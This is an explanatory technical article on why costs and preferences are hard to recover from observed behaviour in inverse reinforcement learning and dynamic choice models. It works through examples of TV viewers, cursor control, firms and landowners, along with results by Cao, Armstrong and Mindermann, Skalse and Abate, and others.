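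Anna enjoys watching, but being tired has a cost of 2 for her, whatever she does that evening. Ben doesn't mind being tired, but watching has a cost of 1.8 for him, perhaps because he feels he is wasting the evening. Potential shaping with Φ = 0 for rested and Φ = −2 for tired turns Anna's costs into Ben's.

For Anna, watching avoids the cost of 1 for stopping but adds a discounted tiredness cost of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it is 0.8 worse than stopping. For Ben, it is also 0.8 worse, since 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Both therefore watch on 31% of evenings, whether rested or tired, and no amount of recorded behaviour can distinguish them.

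Now suppose they go on holiday and can sleep in, so they are rested every evening whatever they did the night before. Anna no longer has a reason to hold back and watches on 73% of evenings, while Ben still watches on 31%.

The two cost functions lead to different behaviour on holiday because the refund in the shaping formula depends on the dynamics. Ben's cost of 1.8 for watching equals Anna's expected cost from tiredness only as long as watching causes tiredness. If Ben's cost depended on the next state as well as the action, and so applied only when tiredness followed, it would disappear on holiday and the two viewers would still behave alike. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind preserves the best policy under any dynamics.

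### One free number for each state

Under noisy choice, potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this by describing every cost function that fits a given policy π. With a uniform baseline, the analyst can choose any number v(s) for each state, and

c(s, a) = −λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

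is then the only cost function for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v(s) is the total future cost V(s). To check that it works, add β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) to both sides. The total cost of action a becomes v(s) − λ log π(a | s), and putting this into the softmax rule returns π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown costs. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n degrees of freedom remain. For Anna and Ben, there are four costs and two observed frequencies. One of the two remaining degrees of freedom is the harmless constant, and the other is how much of the cost of watching comes from tiredness. Setting v to zero in every state gives −λ log π, the cost function of a cloned policy.

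If the baseline is unknown, even more cost functions fit the same behaviour, as in the autoplay example. Adamczyk and colleagues show that replacing one baseline with another leaves behaviour unchanged if the analyst adds λ log(p_new/p_old) to the cost of each action, where p_new and p_old are the action's probabilities under the new and old baselines.

The discount factor β is also undetermined, because the formula gives a cost function for any value of β. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits this result to Rust (1994). To identify the discount factor, economists use *exclusion restrictions*, assumptions that something changes the future consequences of an action without changing its cost today. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) placed such a restriction on the difference in expected discounted utility between two sequences of choices. Abbring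 and Daljord (2020) placed theirs on current utilities, which are easier to reason about.

Whether tomorrow is a day off is a plausible candidate, since it affects how tired the viewer will be but probably not how much they enjoy tonight's episode. A viewer who watches more before days off must care about the future to some extent, but it is harder to say how much. Anna's log odds of watching are 1.8 higher on those nights, which fits a β of 0.9 and a cost of tiredness of 2, but also a β of 0.6 and a cost of 3. Telling these two pairs of values apart requires a further assumption or other evidence.

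### Which control rules are optimal for something

Cao and colleagues' formula fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Kalman allowed only quadratic costs, so a stable control rule can fail his test.

Suppose someone uses a joystick to keep a cursor on a target. Let x be the distance from the target. Without correction, the cursor drifts away at speed x. The person pushes it back at speed u = Kx, where K is the strength of the response, so any K above 1 eventually brings the cursor back. The candidate costs are

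∫ (q x² + u²) dt, with q ≥ 0

where q is how much the person dislikes being off target relative to effort. If the lowest achievable total from distance x is Px², the best push satisfies

0 = minᵤ [ q x² + u² + 2Px(x − u) ]

The minimum is at u = Px, so K = P. Substituting this gives q = K(K − 2). Someone who responds with K = 3 must have q = 3, so the analyst recovers the cost exactly, apart from its scale. But K = 1.5 would need q = −0.75, which would mean that the person likes being off target.

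A weak response takes so long to bring the cursor to the target that it uses more effort in total. From a starting distance of 1, the total effort is K²/(2(K − 1)), which is 2.25 for K = 1.5 and 2 for K = 2. The weaker response also leaves the cursor off target for longer, so nobody who dislikes both effort and error would choose it. For this system, Kalman's return-difference condition reduces to K ≥ 2.

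Ambiguity returns when the state has more than one variable. If the cursor has both a position and a speed, the control rule has two numbers, while a quadratic cost on the state has three coefficients. With n state variables, the rule has n numbers and the cost has n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, so a restriction that rules out some behaviour may still leave many cost functions that fit the behaviour it allows.

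### Fixing the cost of one action

Magnac and Thesmar gave the standard conditions under which only one utility function fits the observed behaviour in a dynamic discrete choice model. The analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the noise and the utility of one reference action in every state, then uses the Hotz-Miller inversion to calculate the utilities of all the other actions.

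Analysts can make other assumptions instead, for example that the cost of a new engine doesn't depend on the old one's mileage. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) points out that any set of assumptions that yields a single answer is equivalent to fixing the reference action's costs at some values, so the answer is right only if those values are right.

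Analysts often set the cost of doing nothing to zero. This is harmless in a one-off decision, where only the difference between options matters, but it can change the conclusion in a dynamic one. Suppose an analyst studies Anna and sets the cost of stopping to zero in both states. The method then returns a cost of 0.8 for watching, whether she is rested or tired, and no cost for tiredness. These are Ben's costs with 1 subtracted from each.

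Anna's true cost of stopping is 1 when she is rested and 3 when she is tired. By setting both to zero, the analyst assumes that being tired doesn't bother her on evenings when she stops. The analyst then mistakes someone who cares a great deal about sleep for someone who dislikes television, and can't detect the error from the fit.

In *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, Gao (2026) gives a general test for such conventions. An analyst may fix a value for convenience if the quantity of interest is the same for every set of unknowns that the model treats as equivalent. Otherwise, the answer depends on the value chosen. Percentage changes often fail this test. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in kelvin. Similarly, "the advertisement raised the viewer's costs by 10%" is arbitrary if the analyst chose where zero lies.

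### The same costs under different conditions

Observing behaviour under more than one set of conditions can replace the assumption about a reference action. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people have the same cost function but different discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, their behaviour determines the cost function up to a constant. The analyst must know both discount factors and both sets of dynamics. The behaviour can also come from one person at different times, as long as that person's costs don't change.

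The example shows how this works. Apart from the harmless constant, every cost function that fits Anna's record has the same form for some number k:

- stopping costs 1
- watching costs 0.9k
- being tired costs 2 − k, whatever the viewer does

Anna is k = 0 and Ben is k = 2. Now add a viewer with the same costs but β = 0.5. That viewer's log odds of watching are

1 − 0.9k − 0.5(2 − k) = −0.4k

so each value of k predicts a different frequency. If the impatient viewer watches half the time, k is 0 and the shared costs are Anna's. If they watch on 31% of evenings, k is 2 and the costs are Ben's. The holiday would also settle the matter, because the log odds are then 1 − 0.9k.

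This kind of evidence can also show that no shared cost function exists. Under every value of k, the model predicts that the impatient viewer watches equally often when rested and when tired. If the observed frequencies differ, either the two viewers have different costs or the behavioural model is wrong.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement of "sufficiently different" conditions into a calculation. Write the formula for c(s, a) once for each person and set the two expressions equal:

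−λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = −λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the 2n values of v₁ and v₂. The cost function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one degree of freedom. The method extends to any number of people. If two people differ only in their discount factors, the condition is that different actions change the state in sufficiently different ways. Cao and colleagues find that varying the discount factor is always enough for linear systems with quadratic costs.

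Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of people is enough when part of the state is *exogenous*, meaning that it evolves independently of what anyone does and of the rest of the state. For example, a viewer may hate rainy evenings, but because they can't affect the weather, the dislike never influences their choices. Missing this dislike doesn't affect predictions as long as the weather stays outside the viewer's control, but it would matter to anyone using the cost function to judge how well off the viewer is.

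A fixed deadline can help identify the cost function, as a second environment can. If the cost function stays the same from day to day and the analyst knows what the final state is worth, the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches shows how much each choice depended on its future consequences. If Anna's and Ben's problem ended after tonight and tomorrow's tiredness didn't count, Anna would watch with a probability of 73% and Ben with a probability of 31%. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which a fixed deadline identifies the cost function up to a constant, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021) on problems without chance events. The person must be able to reach every state by the same step, and different sequences of actions must divide the person's time between the states in sufficiently different ways.

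Even when these conditions hold, costs may be hard to tell apart in practice. If the second viewer's discount factor is 0.85 instead of 0.5, the rank condition still holds, but viewers with Anna's costs watch on 33.2% of evenings and viewers with Ben's on 31.0%. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 1,700 evenings to have an even chance of detecting this difference, compared with about 23 when the discount factor is 0.5. Another problem is that small errors in estimated dynamics can change the rank of a matrix.

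### How quickly the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data an analyst needs to estimate whatever behaviour does determine. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features and that the person chooses noisily over a fixed number of steps. They prove that the squared error in the weights and the excess Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's trajectories and the model's both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier guarantees for how well the recovered costs account for behaviour fell only as 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth now takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. When the dynamics are deterministic and the assumed form of the cost is right, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic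 factor.

The guarantee still holds when the assumed form is wrong, but the weights then converge to the best-fitting ones rather than the person's own. The measure of error also ignores differences in weights that do not affect behaviour, so the faster rate does not reduce the ambiguity.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to select one cost function from all those that fit, and bound the error in estimating it. The rule gives the method a definite target, but they are clear that it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If Anna's costs are not the ones the rule selects, more data will bring the estimate closer to the selected costs rather than to hers.

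### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't always need to know which cost function is right. The table shows how often Anna and Ben would watch after various changes.

| Change | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| A fee worth 1 for each episode | 14% | 14% |
| They can sleep in | 73% | 31% |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
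| Every cost of watching is halved | 42% rested, 67% tired | 52% |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the cost of taking one action forever with the cost of taking the other forever. Starting rested, Anna would incur a total cost of 18 if she always watched, all of it from tiredness, and 10 if she always stopped. Ben's totals are the same. Behaviour depends only on the difference, which is 8 for both, and the analyst can calculate that difference from the record without knowing whether the costs are Anna's or Ben's.

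A fee of 1 adds 10 to the cost of always watching, so the difference becomes 18 for both Anna and Ben, and they respond in the same way. When they can sleep in, the cost of always watching is 0 for Anna but still 18 for Ben, so they respond differently.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if costs change by amounts known in advance, every cost function that fits the behaviour gives the same prediction. The same is true if an action is removed, provided the dynamics of the remaining actions stay the same. Predictions generally depend on which cost function the analyst chose if the dynamics or discount factor change, if the cost of one action changes by a percentage, or if one group is given another group's costs for some actions. If an action is added, the prediction is the same under every fitting cost function only if the new action's costs and dynamics are suitable combinations of those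 of existing actions.

Predicting welfare takes more information than predicting behaviour. If every cost doubles, the analyst can predict what the person will do but not how much worse off they will be, because Anna and Ben start from different total costs. If the change is a known fee, the analyst can calculate both the behaviour and the loss.

The errors can be large, as an example with a simulated firm shows. The firm decides in each period whether to operate in a market, with a true entry cost of 9, a fixed running cost of 5.5 and a scrap value of 10 on leaving. An analyst who assumes a scrap value of zero can reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly, but estimates an entry cost of −0.5, which would mean that the firm is paid to enter. Assuming a fixed cost of zero instead fits the behaviour equally well and gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120.

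When demand is low, a firm outside the market enters with a probability of 73%. A subsidy of 0.9 raises this to 80%, which both analysts predict correctly. A 10% cut in the entry cost is also worth 0.9 to the real firm, so it has the same effect. But the analyst who set the scrap value to zero predicts a slight fall in entry, because the entry cost in that analyst's model is negative and shrinking it by 10% makes entry more expensive. The analyst who set the fixed cost to zero predicts that the firm will enter almost every time.

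An analyst who knows part of the cost function from another source can predict behaviour under some new dynamics. In the same simulation, both analysts correctly predict the response to a change in how demand fluctuates, because they know how the firm's operating profit depends on demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions of this kind are sound for the same reason, as long as the assumed form of the cost is right. For example, an analyst who knows how a viewer's costs depend on the price of electricity can predict how the viewer would respond to more volatile prices.

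Behaviour determines fewer predictions when people react to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that in models of competing firms, even known additive changes no longer give a single prediction. The same problem may arise in work on social networks, where each person's posts change what others see. An analyst can still calculate the range of outcomes consistent with the data, as *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) does for firms' decisions to export.

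Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues also tested a normalisation on real decisions, using satellite-based records of whether American landowners planted crops. An earlier model by Scott had set the cost of switching a field out of crops, or keeping it out, to zero. The three economists re-estimated the model without that assumption, using the resale price of farmland to measure the total future value of owning a field. Since v(s) stands for this total, the prices supply the values that behaviour leaves undetermined, provided the land market works as the economists assume.

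The data rejected the zero costs. Both versions of the model gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. Their predictions differed for a change that raised the cost of replanting a field without leaving it fallow for a year, similar to a tax on fertiliser. The version with the zero costs predicted 32% more cropland, while the version that used land prices predicted 16% less.

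## Mathematical results on wrong assumptions about human error

Observing someone under different dynamics can identify their costs only if the analyst knows how that person turns costs into choices. For Anna, stopping costs 1, being tired costs 2, and λ is 1. Another person, Carla, has the opposite sign on every cost and on λ. Choices in the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation depend only on the ratio of costs to λ, so the two reversals cancel. Carla likes being tired and likes stopping, but she tends to choose whichever action she thinks is worse. Both women therefore watch on 31% of evenings at home and 73% on holiday, and no change to the dynamics, the discount factor or the deadline would distinguish them. A fee would do so only if the analyst assumed that Carla dislikes paying it.

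Hardly anyone would believe in Carla, but the record gives no reason to prefer Anna.

### Planners and costs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into a policy. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that limited data is not a problem.

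A planner and a reward function fit a person if together they produce the person's observed policy. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because the analyst can combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the observed policy. The analyst therefore cannot use behaviour to rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

An earlier example was a viewer who stays up until one every night and regrets it every morning. Here are five accounts of that viewer, in terms of costs, which all produce the same behaviour:

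| Planner | Costs |
|---|---|
| Gives tomorrow too little weight | Being tired is costly |
| Chooses whatever costs least tonight | −1 for what the viewer does, 0 for anything else |
| Chooses whatever costs most tonight | 1 for what the viewer does, 0 for anything else |
| Does the same thing whatever the costs | 0 for everything |
| Reverses the sign of every cost, then gives tomorrow too little weight | Being tired is a benefit |

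A friend would probably give the account at the top. One planner always chooses the option that minimises a contrived cost function tonight, while the other always chooses the option that maximises the negative of that function.

The choice between these accounts matters for helping the viewer. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to an assistant that doesn't know the person's reward function. For any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

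### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest hypothesis, as scientists usually do when many fit, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
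2. A program that generates the policy needs only a short addition to generate one of the contrived pairs, such as "−1 for what the policy recommends, 0 for anything else". So the contrived pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function adds very little, so the intended pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. The intended pair is probably more complex than the contrived ones.

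They prove the first three steps for any programming language in which these instructions are short, and conjecture the last. They support the conjecture by pointing out that the intended pair has to include the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. So even a complete description of behaviour may leave open how to divide it into aims and errors.

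The conjecture could be false. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might use both, and the intended pair would then be about as simple as the contrived ones. But simplicity would still not distinguish the intended pair from the contrived ones, or from its opposite, which would have about the same length.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take a long time to run still leaves the planner that ignores all costs among the simplest, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each contrived pair has nearly all its complexity in one of them. Even if the two must be about equally complex, a combination that uses one contrived pair in half of all situations and another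 in the rest can meet that requirement.

A physicist could put almost all the information about the history of the universe into the laws of nature, or almost all of it into the initial conditions, without changing any prediction. This could be raised as an objection to the argument, since few people conclude that physics is hopeless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, contrasts the two cases. A physicist can use either of two theories that will always make the same predictions. The same predictions also hold for Anna and Carla, but someone who wants to make their evenings better has to know whether to help them sleep or keep them awake.

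### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as nearly rational, and observation alone can't justify them. One example is "λ is positive", which is enough to exclude Carla. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. Psychologists could try to identify them. But agreement would show only that people share the assumptions, and whole cultures can differ about why someone acted as they did.

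Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are strong enough to beat almost any hand he could have, but he is betting very confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. These goals are opposites in this hand, but someone who could read the steps of Alice's reasoning could tell which one she has, provided they knew what each step referred to. If Alice is human, they would need to know what her patterns of brain activity stand for, which requires further assumptions.

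Asking people doesn't avoid the problem completely, since what they say is also behaviour. The viewer's regret is evidence that they dislike being tired only if the analyst assumes that regret reflects what the viewer wants. This assumption is reasonable and much weaker than assuming that every choice is nearly optimal, but the analyst can't confirm it from the record of evenings.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view less formally. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem and considered it wide open. A more accurate model of the person gets closer to perfect imitation, but doesn't show which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He wrote that the model of error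 "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He thought simple error models work in narrow domains where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Analysts usually know something about the planner, and often choose a specific behavioural model that they know is somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) precisely defines what it means for a model to tolerate an error, and works out which errors the usual models tolerate.

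Suppose a person's true costs produce behaviour by one rule, but the analyst assumes another. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a cost function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust to the real one if, whatever the person's true costs, the observed behaviour is possible under the assumed rule and the recovered cost function is acceptable. "Acceptable" can mean that the same policies are best under the recovered and true costs or, more strictly, that both cost functions rank all policies in the same order.

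| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | None | None |
| Noisy choice now, best choices later | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | A wrong λ only |
| Noisy choice throughout (the soft Bellman equation) | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong λ only |
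| Any of these, with a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics | None | None |

An analyst who assumes exact optimisation cannot treat any action as a mistake. If the best policy is to stop at midnight and the viewer stops at one, the analyst will infer costs under which one o'clock is the best time to stop.

Models that allow for random mistakes do better. Suppose a viewer chooses the better action 60% of the time, however much is at stake. This violates the softmax rule, under which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. An analyst who assumes that the viewer chooses noisily now but would choose the best actions later will still identify the best action in every state, although the inferred sizes of the costs will be wrong. This result doesn't hold for a viewer who usually chooses the worse action, such as the viewer who stays up until 1 a.m.

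A wrong λ leaves the ranking of policies correct, but it can still lead to wrong predictions, such as the one about a fee in the autoplay example.

### How large the errors can be

These results treat a recovered cost function as either acceptable or not. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how wrong it could be. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 is very large.

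One proof shows that none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one. The same is true if the assumed dynamics are wrong. For the noisy models, even a very small error in the estimated policy rules out any guarantee below 1. For example, a viewer who watches on 50.1% of evenings slightly prefers watching, but an analyst who estimates 49.9% would infer the opposite preference. The result covers people who are nearly indifferent because their large costs almost cancel, as well as those whose costs are all small. The mistake would hardly matter if it affected only the second group.

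Suppose tonight's episode is the last of the series, so stopping has a cost of 100, and the viewer has an exam tomorrow, so being tired has a cost of 110. With β = 0.9, tomorrow's tiredness counts as 99, so watching is better by 1, and with λ = 1 the viewer would watch on 73% of such evenings. An analyst who knows the cost of stopping but assumes β is 0.88 infers a cost of 112.5 for tiredness. Someone who then advises the viewer using these costs and the correct β would count tomorrow's tiredness as 101.25 and recommend stopping.

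With everyday costs, the same mistake makes almost no difference. If stopping cost 3 and tiredness cost 2.2, watching would be better by 1.02, and the recovered costs would give 0.98.

For the dynamics, Skalse and Abate use an agent on a slippery grid, where each move may slide diagonally. They construct two reward functions that behaviour on this grid can't distinguish, because the possible slides average out and make moving right equally attractive under both. Without the slipping, one rewards moving right and the other moving left.

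These are worst-case results, as Skalse and Abate say, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. An analyst may avoid the problem by assuming that a person's costs don't include large terms that nearly cancel, but only if that assumption is true. Choices about saving or education often do weigh a large cost now against a large benefit later, and published estimates of people's discount rates differ by much more than the 0.02 in the example.

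The theorems don't show how often large errors occur. Chan and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on this from tests of IOC with many models of bias from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards in that study, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

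### Actions, information and plans

A behavioural model also includes assumptions about the person's situation. Machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe three sources of error in these assumptions. They argue that each can lead to false conclusions about someone's values even when the model predicts the recorded actions well.

If the analyst wrongly believes that an action was available to a person, not taking it will look like a preference. For example, a viewer who can't find the remote control may seem to prefer whatever is on. It can also be unclear what counts as an action, as when Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Labelling the reflex as an action in software already assumes an answer to whether it shows what the pilot values.

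**Information.** Someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but an analyst who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. The same mistake can distort an estimate of Anna's costs. If she wrongly believes that late nights don't make her tired, she will watch on 73% of evenings. An analyst who knows that her cost of stopping is 1, and assumes she understands the effects of late nights, will infer that her cost of being tired is zero, when it is actually 2.

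Suppose a student spends 99 days on boring exercises to pass an exam on day 100. A model in which the student enjoys boring exercises predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the exam could be right on all 100, but small errors in how it represents the student's plan can easily make it right on fewer than 99.

Suppose the first model assigns boring exercises a probability of 99% every day. Its log probability for the whole record is 99 log 0.99 + log 0.01, or −5.6. To fit equally well, the model with the exam has to assign the student's actual choice an average probability of about 94.6% a day. At 94% it fits worse, and an analyst who selects models by fit will conclude that the student likes boring exercises. Cancelling the exam would expose the mistake, because the student would probably stop doing them.

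More detailed data might favour the correct model, since the student's choice of exercises would match the exam syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but note that in language modelling, models that treated sentences as simple sequences of words predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure. The necessary data may also be missing. An online service might record the student reading course notes but not taking the exam, and many datasets contain short records of many people rather than long records of a few.

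De Font-Reaulx (2025) addresses the same confusion of means and ends in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an analyst might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated should be worth 1.5 to her. An analyst can therefore predict what she would think of a vaccine she has never been offered. IOC can already express this if the dynamics include the risk of flu. But the inference still requires Miriam's beliefs, and it assumes her values fit together rationally.

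### Modelling the mistakes

One response is to add known biases to the behavioural model. In work published in 2015 and 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome d days away gets 1/(1 + kd) of the weight it would have today, so a short delay matters most when the outcome is imminent.

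Steinhardt and Evans show the difference this makes by simulating a procrastinator called Alice. She has nine days to finish a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort, and she does it on the last day. With k = 1, the effort feels half as large if she puts the task off until tomorrow, which she can do on every day except the last. After six days of waiting, a model in which Alice optimises with some random noise gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. After she finishes, its estimate of how much she cares is only slightly higher than it was at the start. A model that also allows hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

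That model must assume that Alice's actual bias is on the analyst's list. If she was waiting for a colleague's data, neither model is right. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model another limitation. They assume that people plan only partway, act, and then plan again, so the researchers can infer goals even from plans that fail.

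Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's biases from data instead of listing them in advance, estimating the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps. They concluded that the approach faces considerable practical difficulties. Besides the observed behaviour, it also needs some information about how the person plans. The analyst might know the rewards in some tasks and learn from those how the person errs, or might start by assuming that the person is close to noisily rational and then adjust the model. Knowing the rewards in some tasks helps with the others only if the person makes the same kinds of mistake in both.

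Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied false beliefs in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), using tasks with known rewards. They assumed that people choose nearly optimally given their beliefs about the dynamics, and that these beliefs may be wrong. Their method starts from the soft Bellman equation but treats the reward as known and the dynamics as unknown. It looks for the dynamics that make the person's recorded actions most probable.

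Watching someone do one task isn't enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If they are always trying to reach the same place, anything they do is consistent with believing that every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals. They also tried allowing only beliefs in which each action has an effect that one of the actions really has.

In a simulated grid world, ordinary IOC failed to recover the rewards of agents with false beliefs, but succeeded once it used the beliefs the new method found. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

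Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew which of the nine possible landing sites was the goal each time. Most players crashed often, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. The dynamics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game.

The researchers used these dynamics to help the players. Whenever someone pressed a button, the software worked out where they expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

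The method requires the analyst to know the real dynamics and people's goals in the training tasks, and it assumes that their beliefs don't change as they practise. Researchers can set the goal in a game by telling players where to land, but a streaming service can't choose its viewers' reasons for watching.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare the recovered beliefs with the players' real ones, and take the success of the assistance as indirect support. But the assistance also slowed the spacecraft by about 30%, which might help any player, including one who understands gravity but can't press the buttons fast enough. The recovered dynamics may therefore reflect the players' reflexes as much as their beliefs.

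## Simulations in which the true cost is known

To check whether a method recovers the true cost function, a researcher has to know what it is. Researchers can set people a goal or pay them by a known rule, but they may also care about effort, boredom or looking foolish. In a simulation, the researcher writes down the whole cost function, computes the optimal behaviour for it, and gives the method only that behaviour. The researcher can then compare the recovered costs with the true ones, term by term.

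A simulated person minimises a cost function because a researcher programmed it to, so simulations can't show that real people minimise one, or that their costs have the form the method assumes. Simulations are mainly useful for exposing failures, since there is little reason to trust a method with people if it can't recover a known cost function.

### A controller that keeps replanning

People often plan a few steps ahead, take the first step and then plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. An observer sees only the first action of each plan. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) work out what an observer can learn from these first actions when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic.

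Suppose someone moves a cursor towards a target in steps. A move of u from distance x has a cost of q(x + u)² + u², where q again weighs being off target against effort. If q = 1 and they plan one step ahead, the best move covers half the distance. If they plan two steps ahead, it covers 60%, because a larger move now also lowers the cost of the next step. An analyst who sees moves of 60% will correctly infer that q is 1 if they know the person plans two steps ahead, but will infer that q is 1.5 if they think the person plans only one step ahead.

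In general, suppose the state consists of n numbers and each action of m numbers, and the analyst records K decisions. If the cost function has p unknown coefficients once its scale is fixed, the analyst can recover them all only if

p ≤ Km and p ≤ m(n + 1)

The first condition requires at least as many recorded numbers as unknowns, and the second applies however long the record is. Under these assumptions the first action is always u = Mx + b, where M has mn entries and b has m, so behaviour at one planning horizon determines at most m(n + 1) numbers. If the costs have no linear terms, b is zero and the limit falls to mn.

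Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a unique answer. To test for uniqueness exactly, Jin and colleagues treat the unseen later actions of each plan as extra unknowns and check whether the resulting polynomial equations have only one acceptable solution.

An analyst who can't recover the costs may still be able to predict actions. Jin and colleagues prove that all cost functions that exactly fit the recorded actions predict the same first action at every state in the *affine hull* of the recorded states. The affine hull of two states is the whole line through them, and the affine hull of three states not on one line is the whole plane through them. If the state is just the cursor's distance from the target, two different distances are enough to predict the action at every other distance. New observations inside the hull add no information about the costs, so an analyst with exact data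 would need states outside it to learn more.

The proof uses only u = Mx + b. Two rules of this form that agree at the recorded states must agree throughout the hull, so an analyst who fitted such a rule directly, without any cost function, would have the same guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the linear model being accurate. A real hand has a top speed, so its response to a distant target won't follow the same linear rule. Outside the hull, the error is at most the distance to the hull multiplied by the size of the difference between the fitted and true M, but the analyst doesn't know that difference.

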